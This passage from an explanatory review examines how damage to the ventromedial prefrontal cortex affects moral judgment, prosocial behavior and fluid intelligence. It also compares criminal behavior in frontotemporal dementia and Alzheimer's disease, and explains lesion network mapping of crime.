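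A preference for the greater good cannot explain this leniency, because nobody benefits from an attempted poisoning. The patients seem to have given bad intentions less weight than usual. Judging acts by results alone would explain both the leniency and their answers to the dilemmas, since five survivors are a better result than one, but the patients did distinguish accidents from deliberate harm, and failed attempts from innocent acts.

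Young and colleagues suggest that these patients respond emotionally to events they witness but not to things they have to infer, such as someone's wish to kill. The study did not measure emotion during the task, so this remains a guess based on earlier experiments. General slowness or confusion is a less likely explanation, since the patients took no longer than other people and had trouble with only one kind of story. The exact pattern is not settled, however, because *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex*, a review of this research, describes the patients' judgments of accidental harm as abnormal too.

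### Limits of imaginary cases

In the 2007 Iowa experiment, the patients gave unusual answers to 13 of the 50 stories, and healthy people disagreed with one another about those 13. A utilitarian answer is also not immoral. Philosophers since Jeremy Bentham have argued that people ought to act for the greatest overall good, and half of the healthy participants' answers agreed with that view. The leniency toward failed poisoners is harder to defend, because even a utilitarian has reason to condemn someone who may well try again.

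A larger problem is that nobody knows what the patients would do on a real bridge. According to IEET, an organization that publishes on ethics and technology, Damasio and his coauthors warned against using their results to predict how people would act. Heinzelmann, Ugazio and Tobler (2012) note in *Practical Implications of Empirically Studying Moral Decision-Making* that moral judgment predicts moral action only weakly in healthy people too. They cite the view that good conduct also requires noticing that a situation raises a moral issue, wanting to do the right thing above all else, and persisting. EVR's sound answers and ruined finances are an extreme example of the gap between judgment and action. Experiments in which someone gains or loses money come closer to testing real conduct, though the sums are small.

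### Unfair offers and other games with money

In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything, so someone who cared only about the money would accept any offer above zero. In 2007 Michael Koenigs and Daniel Tranel found that patients with vmPFC damage rejected unfair offers more often than healthy people did. *The role of social cognition in decision making* points out that the same patients gave utilitarian answers to the dilemmas. A simple lack of emotion cannot explain both results, because unemotional patients would have accepted the money.

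In their paper on the dilemmas, Koenigs and his coauthors had already proposed that vmPFC damage reduces patients' concern for others but also weakens their control over their own frustration. The first effect would explain their answers to the dilemmas, and the second their reactions to unfair offers. Poor control of frustration also matches the irritability that relatives often describe. According to Messimeris and colleagues, however, the patients reported no more anger than healthy people after unfair offers. In a later experiment, patients rejected unfair offers more often than healthy people when the money was an abstract amount to be paid later, but at the normal rate when the cash was on hand. Perhaps they were no angrier than other people but cared less about money that was not yet in front of them. Contrary to the original result, patients in another study were more willing than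 healthy people to accept unfair offers.

Messimeris and colleagues also review three other games, in which the results point in different directions.

| Game | What the player decides | What patients with vmPFC damage did |
|---|---|---|
| Dictator game | How much of a sum to give to a stranger, who has no say | Gave less than healthy people |
| Trust game | How much to return to an investor whose money has tripled | Returned less than healthy people |
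| Public good game | How much to put into a pot that grows and that all players share equally | Cooperated more, in the one study available |

In a more lifelike version of the ultimatum game, participants first overheard another player talking about a personal tragedy. Healthy people then offered more money to a partner they believed was suffering, but patients with vmPFC damage did not.

Patients are also less reluctant than other people to deal with someone described to them as unsavory, and they have trouble revising their opinion of a person after seeing how that person behaves. EVR did something similar when he put his savings into a business with a man his company had fired.

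In most of these games, including the dictator and trust games, a player who gives less keeps more, so a small gift could mean that the patient cares less about other people or more about money. Two recent experiments separate these explanations by having people play for themselves in some rounds and for a stranger in others.

### Learning to win money for someone else

In *Ventromedial prefrontal cortex lesions disrupt learning to reward others*, Gueguen, Cutler and colleagues (2025) tested 28 patients with vmPFC damage, 21 patients with damage elsewhere and 124 healthy people. These are large patient groups for a field in which most studies have fewer than ten patients. In each round, participants chose between two unfamiliar symbols. One symbol gave 100 points 75% of the time, and the other did so 25% of the time. Participants had to learn by trial and error which was better, and new symbols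 appeared every 16 rounds.

There were 48 rounds in each of three conditions. The points became money for the player in one condition and for a second participant in another. In the third, the points appeared on the screen but were worth nothing. This condition served as a control because it required exactly the same learning. The player had seen only the second participant's gloved hand, waving from behind a door. This participant was in fact a colleague of the researchers, but no player reported any suspicion.

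To find out how people learned, the researchers fitted a mathematical model to their choices. The player is assumed to keep an estimate, V, of what each symbol pays. After a result r, the estimate changes as follows:

V_new = V_old + α(r − V_old)

The difference in brackets is the prediction error, which measures how much better or worse the result was than expected. The learning rate, α, sets how far one result moves the estimate. If a player expects 50 points and gets 100, the prediction error is +50. With a learning rate of 0.2, the new estimate is 60, and with a rate of 0.6 it is 80. A high rate can be a disadvantage because even the good symbol gives no points one time in four, and a player who reacts too strongly to that will abandon it. The best-fitting model had six learning rates, one for good surprises and one for bad surprises in each of the three conditions.

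Patients with vmPFC damage did worse when they played for the other person than when they played for nobody. When playing for the other person, they picked the better symbol 57 percent of the time, which is barely distinguishable from guessing. They clearly learned in the other two conditions. Neither comparison group did worse for the other person than for nobody.

The learning rates suggest that this happened because the patients learned too little from successes on the stranger's behalf and reacted too strongly to failures. They adjusted their estimates less when the stranger won than when they themselves won worthless points, and more when the stranger got nothing than when they themselves got nothing.

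The patients with vmPFC damage had not become more selfish. Unlike healthy people and patients with other damage, they did no better when playing for themselves than for nobody. They seem to have lost the extra boost that a real reward gives, whoever receives it. That loss cannot fully explain the results, because they did worse when playing for another person than for nobody. The task was the same, so if they were merely indifferent to the other person, they should have done equally well. The experiment does not explain why they did worse.

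Lesion maps linked difficulty learning for others most closely to damage in the subgenual anterior cingulate cortex, a small area low on the inner wall of the frontal lobe. An earlier brain-scanning study supports this link, having found that activity there tracked prediction errors when people learned for someone else. But nearly all the lesions came from burst blood vessels, which tend to damage the same areas together, so it is hard to isolate the effect of any one area. The lesions were also small, averaging less than three cubic centimeters, so these patients may differ from people like EVR who have had large tumors removed.

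### Effort on a stranger's behalf

*Human ventromedial prefrontal cortex is necessary for prosocial motivation* (Lockwood, Cutler and colleagues, 2024), from the same research group, measured how hard people would work for someone else. It compared 25 patients with vmPFC damage, 15 with damage elsewhere and 40 healthy people. Many of the patients probably took part in both studies, so the two are not independent evidence.

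Each player first squeezed a handle as hard as possible. In each later round, the player chose between resting for one credit and squeezing at 30 to 70 percent of that maximum for two to ten credits. In half of the rounds, the credits went to an anonymous stranger. Resting in those rounds earned the player no extra money, so greed could not explain a choice to rest.

The patients with vmPFC damage earned about as much for themselves as the other groups did. For the stranger, they earned 27 percent less than healthy people and 24 percent less than patients with other damage. The model that best described their choices was

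value = reward − K × effort²

where K expresses how much the effort puts a person off. Every group had a higher K when working for the stranger than when working for themselves. For the patients with vmPFC damage, the K for the stranger was about twice as high as for the patients with other damage, while the K for themselves was the same.

Some patients agreed to work for the stranger and then did not squeeze hard enough. As a group, the patients reached the required force in 95 percent of the rounds they had chosen to work for themselves, but in only 87 percent of those for the stranger. Healthy people managed about 97 percent in both. The patients were strong enough to succeed in nearly all the rounds for themselves, so their failures for the stranger were probably due to low motivation. Lockwood and colleagues call this "superficial prosociality". It resembles the behavior of patients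 who promise to help and do not follow through. However, the difference in force was clear only in comparison with healthy people, not with patients who had other damage.

Patients' willingness to help depended on where in the vmPFC the damage was. Those with damage close to the midline were less willing to help the stranger and more willing to work for themselves. Those with damage slightly further to the side were more willing to help than the other vmPFC patients. If later studies confirm this, studies that treat the vmPFC as one unit may be averaging together patients with opposite changes, which could explain some of the contradictory results from the money games.

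### Willingness to empathize

In *Is damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex associated with impaired empathy?*, Scheffer, Reber and colleagues (2026) expected patients with vmPFC damage to avoid thinking about other people's feelings, which might be why some of them do little for others. They tested 13 of these patients, 13 patients with brain damage elsewhere and 16 healthy people. In each of 40 rounds, participants chose between two decks of cards and then saw a photograph of a child refugee. Choosing one deck meant focusing on the child's feelings, and choosing the other meant describing the child's appearance.

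The patients with vmPFC damage chose the deck about the refugees' feelings 47 percent of the time, patients with other damage 44 percent and healthy people 37 percent. The differences were not significant, and they were in the opposite direction from the prediction. Healthy people said that focusing on the refugees' feelings took more effort than describing their appearance, while the patients with vmPFC damage reported no clear difference. In a second task, participants could imagine either another person's reaction to a picture or their own. All three groups chose the other person's reaction about a third of the time.

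The study had so few patients that it could reliably detect only fairly large differences. Scheffer and colleagues also did not check how well these patients understood other people's feelings. Choosing a deck helped nobody, and a person may be willing to consider a child's feelings for ten seconds but unwilling to squeeze a handle for a stranger. The patients may have found empathy easier because it moved them less.

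### How selective the deficit is

Adults with vmPFC damage keep much of their moral understanding. They reject cruelty for personal gain as firmly as other people do, and they know that an accident is not a crime. Their impairment is harder to describe because it affects both judgments and actions. They give less weight than other people do to the prospect of killing someone, to a stranger's wish to kill, and to a few coins for someone they will never see. In each case the patient has to imagine something or care about someone who is not there. This may be a single impairment, but no experiment has tested the same patients on the dilemmas, the failed poisonings and the handle task to see whether those who respond unusually to one also respond unusually to the others.

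Damage to the vmPFC also seems to impair learning about which of one's acts help other people and which people deserve trust. Adults continue to learn both, so a patient's conduct could get worse over the years as well as on the day of the injury. This complicates the view that patients had complete values before the injury and then lost the use of them. However, the evidence comes from learning which of two symbols pays a stranger, which is not the same as learning a moral rule.

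## Whether intelligence is in fact preserved

The claim that a patient lost good conduct but kept their intelligence depends on how well their intelligence was measured. In most published cases, researchers measured it with a Wechsler IQ test, on which EVR, for example, scored 120 and 108. If a person's Wechsler IQ can stay high while they get much worse at solving new problems, some of these patients may have become less intelligent, which would be enough to explain their bad decisions.

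### High IQs with poor fluid intelligence

*Fluid intelligence after frontal lobe lesions* (Duncan, Burgess and Emslie, 1995) found impairments of 20 to 60 points in fluid intelligence in patients with frontal damage who had superior Wechsler IQs (usually 120 or more). A drop of 40 points from 125 would take someone from the top 5 percent of the population to about the bottom sixth. According to Cipolotti and colleagues, three frontal patients had a large gap between their Wechsler scores and their scores on the Cattell Culture Fair test, a set of timed puzzles about geometric figures, while five patients with damage elsewhere did not.

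Vocabulary and general knowledge keep the total score on a Wechsler intelligence test high, since someone who learned at 12 what "reluctant" means does not have to work it out again at 50. This knowledge seems to resist brain damage so well that Sozer, Griffis and colleagues (2026), in *Cognition disconnected*, left it out when they mapped how lesions affect different abilities.

In the earlier example, ten equally weighted tests all correlate at 0.4. If three of them depend mainly on solving new problems, a patient could drop by two standard deviations on those three, the equivalent of 30 IQ points, and lose only about 13 points on the total. Someone who started at 135 would still score about 122, and a doctor who saw only the total would probably call their intelligence intact.

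Duncan and his coauthors concluded that a patient who does badly on tests of fluid intelligence has lost much of what psychologists mean by general intelligence (g), regardless of their total Wechsler score, because these tests are more closely related to g than other tests are. They suggest that g may largely reflect frontal lobe function.

There were only three patients, and part of the gap may be due to regression to the mean. People who score very high on one test tend to score somewhat lower on another, partly because luck raised their first score. If two tests correlate at 0.7, people who score 128 on the first will average about 120 on the second. That would explain about 8 points of a gap that ranged from 20 to 60.

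### No extra loss in 80 Iowa patients

Tranel, Manzel and Anderson (2008), in *Is the prefrontal cortex important for fluid intelligence?*, looked for the same loss in far more patients and did not find it. They compared 80 people who had prefrontal damage with 80 similar people who had damage outside the frontal lobes. All took Matrix Reasoning, a test much like Raven's Matrices that was added to the third edition of the Wechsler battery to better measure fluid reasoning. Patients with damage to the vmPFC, the dorsolateral cortex or both did as well as the comparison patients on Matrix Reasoning and on IQ in general.

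This is the most direct evidence that vmPFC damage spares fluid intelligence, but the comparison patients also had brain damage. If lesions further back lower fluid intelligence too, equal scores could mean that both groups had declined by the same amount. In a footnote, Tranel and colleagues acknowledge that whether a score is normal depends on what the person would have scored before the injury. They matched the groups on education and occupation, which makes it unlikely that one group started well ahead of the other but cannot show whether both declined.

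They also say that Matrix Reasoning may be a poor measure of fluid intelligence. *An integrative architecture for general intelligence and executive function* (Barbey, Colom and colleagues, 2012) offers some support for this. In that study, 182 veterans with head wounds took the Wechsler battery and five executive tests. Matrix Reasoning had a loading of 0.60 on the general factor, slightly below Vocabulary at 0.63. The Culture Fair test has a published loading of 0.81. Loadings from different batteries are not strictly comparable, but a test that tracks the general factor no better than vocabulary does might well miss the loss that Duncan's team reported.

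### Where damage lowers intelligence

In lesion mapping, researchers compare, for each small piece of the brain, the test scores of patients whose lesions include it with those of patients whose lesions do not. This is more precise than comparing frontal patients with everyone else. If vmPFC damage reduces intelligence, the region should appear on the resulting maps.

Barbey and his coauthors mapped g in the 182 veterans. Gläscher and colleagues had already mapped it in 241 patients (*Distributed neural system for general intelligence revealed by lesion mapping*, 2010), and Sozer's team did so most recently in 473 patients from the Iowa registry. Two other studies focused on fluid intelligence. Cipolotti's team used Raven's Advanced Progressive Matrices, and Alexandra Woolgar and colleagues examined 80 patients in a 2010 study summarized in *Task rules, working memory, and fluid intelligence*.

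| Study | What it measured | Damage that went with low scores | Was the vmPFC implicated? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gläscher and colleagues | g | Frontal and parietal areas, mostly on the left, including the frontal pole, and the fibers between them | No, though the frontal pole is next to it |
| Woolgar and colleagues | Fluid intelligence | The back of the outer frontal surface, the upper inner frontal wall and the middle of the parietal lobe | No |
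| Barbey and colleagues | g | Frontal, parietal and temporal areas, mostly on the left, and the fibers between them | Possibly: part of the inner prefrontal wall, and fibers that lead to the orbitofrontal cortex |
| Cipolotti and colleagues | Fluid intelligence | The outer surface of the right frontal lobe, with a weak contribution from the right parietal lobe | Not in the final analysis |
| Sozer and colleagues | g | The area where the left temporal, parietal and occipital lobes meet, and fibers in the left hemisphere | No |

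The maps differ on which side of the brain matters, and the type of test may be one reason. Raven's Matrices uses figures, while many Wechsler tests use words, which the left hemisphere usually handles. In an earlier study by Cipolotti's group, only right frontal damage significantly lowered scores on Raven's Matrices, and only left frontal damage lowered scores on a verbal reasoning test. However, Sozer and her coauthors found g mainly on the left even though they used about as many visual tests as verbal ones, and they leave the reason open.

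Cipolotti's study provides the best estimate of how much fluid intelligence frontal patients lose. It gave 12 puzzles to 146 patients with frontal lesions, 81 with lesions elsewhere and 165 healthy people. The healthy people solved 8.7 on average and the patients with lesions elsewhere 8.1, not a significant difference. Patients with left frontal damage solved 7.7 and those with right frontal damage 6.5. On an IQ scale, the frontal patients as a group scored about 10 points below the healthy people, and those with right frontal damage about 14 points below. A loss of this size is easy to miss in a small sample. *Cognitive estimation*, with fewer than 100 participants, reports no significant difference on the same test between frontal patients, patients with damage further back and healthy people.

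A simple version of Cipolotti's map included the right frontal pole and the right anterior cingulate cortex, which border or overlap the vmPFC, depending on how one defines it. But when the team used a statistical model to separate the areas that mattered from those that lesions merely tended to include, the main areas left were on the outer surface of the right frontal lobe.

Duncan's group attributes fluid intelligence to what it calls the multiple-demand network, a set of frontal and parietal areas that become active during many kinds of difficult task and include those in Woolgar's study. *Fluid intelligence and naturalistic task impairments after focal brain lesions* (Smith, Pinasco and colleagues, 2022) again found that patients with more damage to this network had lower Culture Fair scores. The correlation was −0.53, or −0.39 without the nine of the 32 patients who had also taken part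 in the earlier research. Cipolotti's team, by contrast, found that damage to the network as a whole made no difference.

The conflict may come from how the two teams measured damage. Smith's team used the volume of network tissue each patient had lost. Cipolotti's team used the share of each lesion that fell inside the network, so a tiny lesion entirely within it counted as 100 percent, while a large lesion that destroyed much more of the network could count as 20 percent. Volume therefore seems the better measure of damage to the network. Cipolotti's team also compared patients with and without any damage to the network, but only 23 of the 176 patients had none.

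Smith's team also measured damage to the default-mode network, a group of regions that are more active at rest than during many tasks. Their definition of the network included the vmPFC. More damage there was weakly correlated (0.21) with higher fluid intelligence rather than lower.

So none of the maps gives strong evidence that the vmPFC is important for intelligence. They could have missed a small effect, because a map can detect little where few patients have damage. Cipolotti's team also studied only patients with lesions on one side of the brain, so none had an injury like EVR's.

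Barbey, Colom and Grafman also studied emotional intelligence, the ability to recognize emotions and reason about them, in veterans from the registry they had used for their map of g. According to the review *Searching for the neural correlates of emotional intelligence*, 152 veterans took a test with scored problems rather than rating themselves. Low scores were associated with damage to the right orbitofrontal cortex, even after the researchers controlled for cognitive intelligence and personality. This suggests that the lower frontal lobe contributes something that IQ tests don't measure. But low scores were also associated with damage to the left parietal cortex and to some of the fiber bundles in the map of g, so the two kinds of intelligence depend partly on the same tissue.

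### Which other deficits a loss of fluid intelligence explains

Patients with frontal lobe damage often do badly on tests of executive function such as card sorting. Psychologists have usually attributed each failure to damage to a particular process, such as the ability to switch between rules, but a general loss of fluid intelligence could produce the same failures. Barbey's team found a correlation of 0.87 between the veterans' scores for general intelligence (g) and for executive function.

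Roca, Parr and colleagues (2010), in *Executive function and fluid intelligence after frontal lobe lesions*, examined how much of each deficit such a loss could explain. Their method amounts to fitting the equation

score = a + bF + cP

where F is a person's Culture Fair IQ and P is 1 for a patient and 0 for a healthy person. The value of c is then the expected difference between a patient and a healthy person who have the same fluid intelligence. If c is close to zero, the patients do badly on the test only to the extent that their fluid intelligence is lower.

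The 44 patients had an average Culture Fair IQ of 91, compared with 104 for 33 healthy people. Both groups had an estimated IQ of about 110 before any injury, judging by vocabulary and reading tests. All the patients took the card sorting test and a fluency test, in which they had a minute to name words beginning with a given letter. Twenty-one of them later took 12 more tests, along with 25 other healthy people. The table shows average scores on the eight tests that the patients did significantly worse on.

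| Test | Patients | Healthy people | Significant difference at equal fluid intelligence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card sorting (errors) | 12.9 | 8.0 | No |
| Fluency (words for three letters) | 34 | 42 | No |
| Iowa Gambling Task (good choices minus bad ones) | −1 | 14 | No |
| Tapping once after one tap but not after two (out of 3) | 2.5 | 2.9 | Yes |
| Explaining proverbs (out of 3) | 1.8 | 2.7 | Yes |
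| Finishing a sentence with a word that does not fit (out of 6) | 3.9 | 5.0 | Yes |
| Hotel task (seconds away from the ideal use of time) | 585 | 319 | Yes |
| Spotting tactless remarks in stories (out of 20) | 17.5 | 19.1 | Yes |

In the Hotel task, participants had 15 minutes to sample five jobs, such as making up bills and sorting coins, each too long to finish in that time. To do well, they had to leave a job that was going fine in order to start the others. The ideal was to spend three minutes on each job, and the patients' times differed from this by a total of almost ten minutes.

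Of these tests, the one with tactless remarks is the closest to social conduct, and low fluid intelligence did not account for the patients' lower scores on it. But the difference was small, and Roca's team could not connect it to the vmPFC. The eight patients with any damage low on the inner frontal wall did no worse than the other 12 who took this test. Across the five tests with a remaining deficit, the patients who scored lowest relative to their fluid intelligence tended to have more damage at the front of the right frontal lobe.

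The gambling result suggests that some frontal patients choose badly in the game because of a general loss of reasoning ability. Roca and colleagues add that a specific problem with risky choices may matter more in other patients, such as those with damage to both sides of the vmPFC.

A difference that is no longer significant may still exist. The gap in fluency came close to significance (p = 0.07), and later studies contradict the fluency result. In *The Influence of Fluid Intelligence, Executive Functions and Premorbid Intelligence on Memory*, frontal patients were still clearly worse at fluency and the Stroop test after the researchers adjusted for fluid intelligence. The patients were about half a standard deviation below healthy people in fluid intelligence but 1.3 standard deviations below them in fluency, so the smaller loss could hardly explain the larger one. *Fluency and rule breaking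 behaviour in the frontal cortex* also concludes that fluency involves more than fluid intelligence.

The finding for card sorting is more consistent. According to *The relationship between executive functions and fluid intelligence in schizophrenia*, Roca's group replicated it in people with Parkinson's disease. The most consistent remaining deficits are on tests that, like the Hotel task, require people to manage several jobs.

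### Errands, hotel jobs and everyday competence

The Hotel task goes back to a 1991 study by Tim Shallice and Paul Burgess, who wanted to know why some patients did well on standard tests but failed at ordinary life. As Smith and colleagues describe it, Shallice and Burgess gave three patients with frontal lobe damage two tasks in which they had to organize their own time. In one, the patients divided 15 minutes between six jobs, following rules about the order and the time for each. In the other, they had to complete a list of errands in a shopping street, also under a set of rules. All three had major difficulties, despite generally good scores on card sorting, fluency and similar tests.

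In an ordinary test, the examiner does much of the organizing that people must do for themselves in daily life. The examiner chooses the problem, says when to begin and moves on to the next item when the time is up. In the shopping street, nobody told the patients which errand to do next or reminded them of the rules. EVR also lacked this kind of direction at times after his operation. For instance, nobody stopped him from spending a whole day washing and shaving.

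Smith's team tested how much of this kind of failure comes from low fluid intelligence. The 32 patients, who had damage in various parts of the brain, had an average Culture Fair IQ of 96, compared with 107 for 30 healthy people. In a shorter Hotel task, with nine minutes for three jobs, the patients' times differed from the ideal by 335 seconds in total, compared with 158 seconds for the healthy people.

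A second task consisted of 12 short stories about everyday situations. After each story, participants answered one social, one emotional and one practical question by choosing among a good answer, a plausible but worse one and a very bad one. The patients chose wrongly 17 percent of the time, and the healthy people did so 12 percent of the time. The patients also took about 10.5 seconds to give a correct answer, compared with 7 for the healthy people.

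The third task tested whether people find it harder to switch activities after a long time on one. Participants judged pictures or words and had to notice a small change in a symbol that signaled when to switch. Healthy people switched as fast after 12 rounds of one activity as after four, but the patients took two thirds of a second longer after 12.

All these differences remained after Smith's team adjusted for fluid intelligence. So although a normal score on Raven's Matrices or the Culture Fair test is more informative than a Wechsler total, it does not guarantee that a patient can manage everyday life.

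Patients with more damage to the default-mode network did no worse than the others, although the team had suspected that such damage would explain the failures. The worst performers had lesions scattered across the brain, and people who did badly on one task did not usually do badly on the others. Smith and her coauthors conclude that such tasks combine so many abilities that damage almost anywhere can impair performance. If they are right, practical competence depends more on many processes working together than on a single faculty, and a patient's difficulty running a household does not by itself indicate damage to the vmPFC.

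These tasks are still very different from managing a marriage or a business partnership. Participants know they are taking a test, and they can't lose their savings in the Hotel task. Also, only 14 patients in the study had damage confined to the frontal lobes. Once fluid intelligence was taken into account, this group no longer gave significantly more wrong answers about the stories, but they still answered more slowly and had difficulty with the other two tasks.

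Patients with major frontal damage may also understand the rules of a task and repeat them correctly, yet fail to follow them, which is known as goal neglect. *Task rules, working memory, and fluid intelligence* raises the possibility that keeping such rules in mind depends especially closely on fluid intelligence. If so, some patients who can recite a moral rule and then break it may do so because they have lost intelligence. The rules in these experiments are arbitrary instructions that nobody has a selfish reason to break, so breaking them can hardly come from bad values.

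### What different patients keep

There is good evidence that damage confined to the vmPFC spares conventional IQ. It probably spares fluid intelligence in many patients too, but researchers have tested this less well. The man injured by an iron bar at the age of nine had damage to both sides of the vmPFC but scored normally on Raven's Matrices. EVR sorted cards well, which makes a large loss of fluid intelligence unlikely, because poor card sorting tends to accompany low Culture Fair scores. However, seven of Roca's patients had damage mainly low on the inner frontal wall, and their Culture Fair scores did not differ significantly from those of the other frontal patients, who as a group had lost some fluid intelligence. Seven people are too few to show whether this group shared that loss. A better study would give the Culture Fair test or Raven's Matrices to a large group of patients with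 damage to both sides of the vmPFC and compare them with healthy people of the same education.

Larger frontal injuries often do reduce intelligence. Vocabulary and knowledge usually survive, but fluid intelligence falls by an average of 10 to 14 points, with some patients losing little and others far more. Some patients like J.S., whose IQ had probably fallen by about two standard deviations, may behave badly partly because they can no longer work out what a situation requires, although C.L.A. had a similar IQ and behaved decently.

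The clearest loss in patients like EVR is practical competence, and in this everyday sense of intelligence, EVR was no longer very intelligent. An employer choosing between him and a reliable accountant with an IQ of 105 would soon prefer the accountant.

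## Evidence from dementia, crime after brain injury, and lesion maps

EVR's case is only half of a double dissociation. The other half would be people who lose much of their intelligence but still treat others decently. The best place to look for them is among people with Alzheimer's disease, which mainly damages the hippocampus and the rear half of the brain and usually impairs memory first. In the rarer behavioral variant of frontotemporal dementia (bvFTD), nerve cells die in the frontal and temporal lobes, and conduct tends to fail before memory does.

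### Crime in frontotemporal dementia and Alzheimer's disease

Liljegren, Naasan and colleagues (2015), in *Criminal Behavior in Frontotemporal Dementia and Alzheimer Disease*, searched the notes on 2,397 patients at a San Francisco memory clinic for words such as "arrest", "shoplifting" and "violence". They counted acts during the illness that broke the law or could have led to legal trouble. The table also includes the semantic variant of primary progressive aphasia, a disease in which people lose the meanings of words. It destroys the front of the temporal lobes and affects part of the orbitofrontal cortex.

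| | bvFTD (171 patients) | Semantic variant (89 patients) | Alzheimer's disease (545 patients) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any criminal behavior | 37.4% | 27.0% | 7.7% |
| Criminal behavior as a first sign of the illness | 14.0% | 7.8% | 2.0% |
| Violence, including threats | 6.4% | 3.4% | 2.0% |
| Reported to the police | 19.9% | 14.6% | 5.1% |

The offenses also differed in kind. About 15 percent of the patients with bvFTD (25 people) stole something, compared with four of the 545 patients with Alzheimer's disease. An 83-year-old woman with Alzheimer's disease walked out of a grocery store with a pie she had not paid for. The store had told her weeks earlier that she could exchange a pie she disliked, and she told the police that she had forgotten to pay. A 59-year-old woman with bvFTD visited a stranger's property every day, although she knew she would be prosecuted if she continued. She also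 liked to empty bags of trash from a moving car and watch each piece bounce. Failing memory and understanding explain the first woman's offense but hardly the second's.

Many patients with bvFTD do fairly well on standard tests of memory and even executive function, and some can say that what they did was wrong. Like EVR, these patients retain their moral knowledge after their moral conduct deteriorates. Liljegren and her coauthors point out that this knowledge puts them at risk in American courts, because the traditional insanity defense requires that defendants did not understand their actions were wrong.

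These rates are partly circular. Doctors diagnose bvFTD largely from changes in behavior, so a patient who steals is more likely to receive that diagnosis. Liljegren, Landqvist Waldö and colleagues (2019), in *Association of Neuropathologically Confirmed Frontotemporal Dementia and Alzheimer Disease*, reduced this problem by studying 220 Swedish patients whose disease was identified by autopsy. Criminal behavior appeared in the records of 42 percent of those with frontotemporal dementia of any type and 15 percent of those with Alzheimer's disease. Of these offenders, 82 percent of those with frontotemporal dementia and 53 percent of those with Alzheimer's offended more than once. However, the researchers knew each diagnosis when they read the records, and doctors who suspected frontotemporal dementia may have asked more about misconduct.

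Among the Swedish patients with frontotemporal dementia, six of the 44 whose brains contained deposits of the protein tau (14 percent) had committed crimes, compared with 44 of the other 75 (59 percent). The rate in the tau group was about the same as in Alzheimer's disease. Many of the patients with tau deposits had diseases that mainly affect structures near the midline and in the brainstem, while the other patients had more damage to the cortex. Liljegren's team therefore suspects that the location of the damage matters more than the protein.

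*Criminal minds in dementia* (Schroeter, Žuvela and Szabo, 2025) combined 14 studies from several countries. On average, the studies reported criminal behavior in 53 percent of patients with bvFTD and 12 percent of those with Alzheimer's disease. In studies that compared the two diseases directly, the odds of criminal behavior were about eight times as high in bvFTD. The review covered 236,360 people, but only 339 of them had bvFTD, and the studies defined criminal behavior in very different ways. Most of the offenses were minor.

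### How early conduct and intellect decline

The figures for first signs suggest that conduct often fails early in bvFTD but rarely in Alzheimer's disease. The contrast is smaller in the Swedish records, where just under half of the offenders with each disease committed their first crime in the first half of the illness. But only 15 patients with Alzheimer's disease had committed any crimes, so a real difference in timing could easily have gone unnoticed.

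Schroeter and his coauthors summarize Finnish police records covering about 90,000 people with dementia. In the four years before diagnosis, people with frontotemporal dementia broke the law most often, followed by people with Alzheimer's disease and then the general population. After diagnosis, offending in both patient groups fell to or below the general population's level.

Offending probably fell because relatives took away the car keys or the patients became too ill to offend, not because their frontal lobes had recovered. This weakens the case that Alzheimer's disease spares conduct, since people who can no longer find their way to a shop have no chance to steal from it. According to *Neurodegenerative Disorders in Criminal Offending and Cognitive Decline Among Aging Inmates*, offending in Alzheimer's disease tends to begin in the middle stages, when memory loss and confusion affect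 judgment, and people in the late stages often cannot carry out a crime at all. However, many people with mild Alzheimer's disease can still shop and drive, so lack of opportunity does not explain why so few of them steal.

Alzheimer's disease also affects conduct. In the Swedish study, 56 percent of these patients did something socially inappropriate, compared with 75 percent of those with frontotemporal dementia. That count excluded physical aggression, and Liljegren found in her doctoral thesis that physical aggression was more common in Alzheimer's disease. Frightened and confused patients may hit people trying to wash or dress them, which would be a different failing from theft without remorse. The two diseases therefore come close to a double dissociation, but they differ in degree.

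A tumor operation leaves damage with a fairly clear edge that stays much the same for years. Frontotemporal dementia spreads through the orbitofrontal cortex, the insula (a fold of cortex deep in the side of the brain), the anterior cingulate cortex and the temporal lobes, so it is hard to attribute a theft to the loss of any one of them. The damage also grows, so a patient who passed the tests in spring may have lost some of that ability by the time of an arrest in winter. This uncertainty about timing matters a great deal for whether conduct can fail while intellect is spared, more than the uncertainty about location does. Liljegren's two studies compared groups of patients by diagnosis. A better test would measure each patient's reasoning and conduct at the same point in the illness.

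### Why collections of offenders cannot show the risk

Most people with frontal damage do not become criminals. The best-known evidence on aggression comes from the Vietnam Head Injury Study, which followed American soldiers with penetrating head wounds. In 1996 Jordan Grafman and colleagues compared 279 of these veterans with 57 healthy controls, using questionnaires given to the men and their families. Veterans with vmPFC damage scored higher for aggression and violence than both the controls and veterans with wounds elsewhere in the brain. But the high scores mostly reflected angry arguments, and families reported physical assaults less often. This pattern is much closer to the irritability that relatives of other vmPFC patients describe than to violent crime.

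Even among the San Francisco patients with bvFTD, 107 of 171 had no recorded offense, under a definition that included urinating in public.

Case reports can't show how often a lesion leads to crime, because doctors write up the patients who offend. Even if only one in 50 people with a certain lesion committed a crime, a collection of reports might contain hundreds of offenders and no one who obeyed the law. The cause of a single crime can also remain unknown. Charles Whitman had a small tumor pressing on his amygdala, but most experts on his case said that nobody could establish a link between the tumor and the killings, as Matschke (2026) recalls in *Forensic neuropathology*.

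### How lesion network mapping works

People who turned to crime after brain damage have lesions in many different parts of the brain, so an ordinary lesion map shows no single area that most of the lesions share. Lesion network mapping, introduced in 2015, instead looks for a network that all the damaged places normally connect to. It has four main steps.

1. Researchers trace each patient's lesion onto a standard picture of the brain, often from an image in an old case report.
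2. They turn to scans of about 1,000 healthy people lying at rest. For each healthy person, they correlate the rise and fall of activity at the site of the lesion with activity at every other point in the brain. The average of these correlations shows which places are normally connected to the site.
3. They repeat this for every lesion, keep only the strong connections, lay the maps on top of one another and count how many lesions are connected to each point.
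4. They compare the result with maps for lesions that caused other symptoms, to find connections specific to the symptom they are studying.

Two places in the brain are "connected" here if their activity tends to rise and fall together, whether or not nerve fibers join them directly. Researchers infer what the lesion disrupted from data on other people's brains, without measuring the patient's own connections.

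### The results on crime and aggression

The neurologist Ryan Darby and colleagues applied the method to crime in *Lesion network localization of criminal behavior* (2018). They studied 17 patients who began to commit crimes after a brain lesion. According to Vanderbilt Health's *Network mapping provides insights into moral decision making*, all 17 lesions were connected to the orbitofrontal cortex and the front of the temporal lobes, and 16 were connected to the vmPFC and the nucleus accumbens, a part of the striatum involved in reward. They found nearly the same pattern in 23 other offenders, though it was less certain that these lesions came before the crimes.

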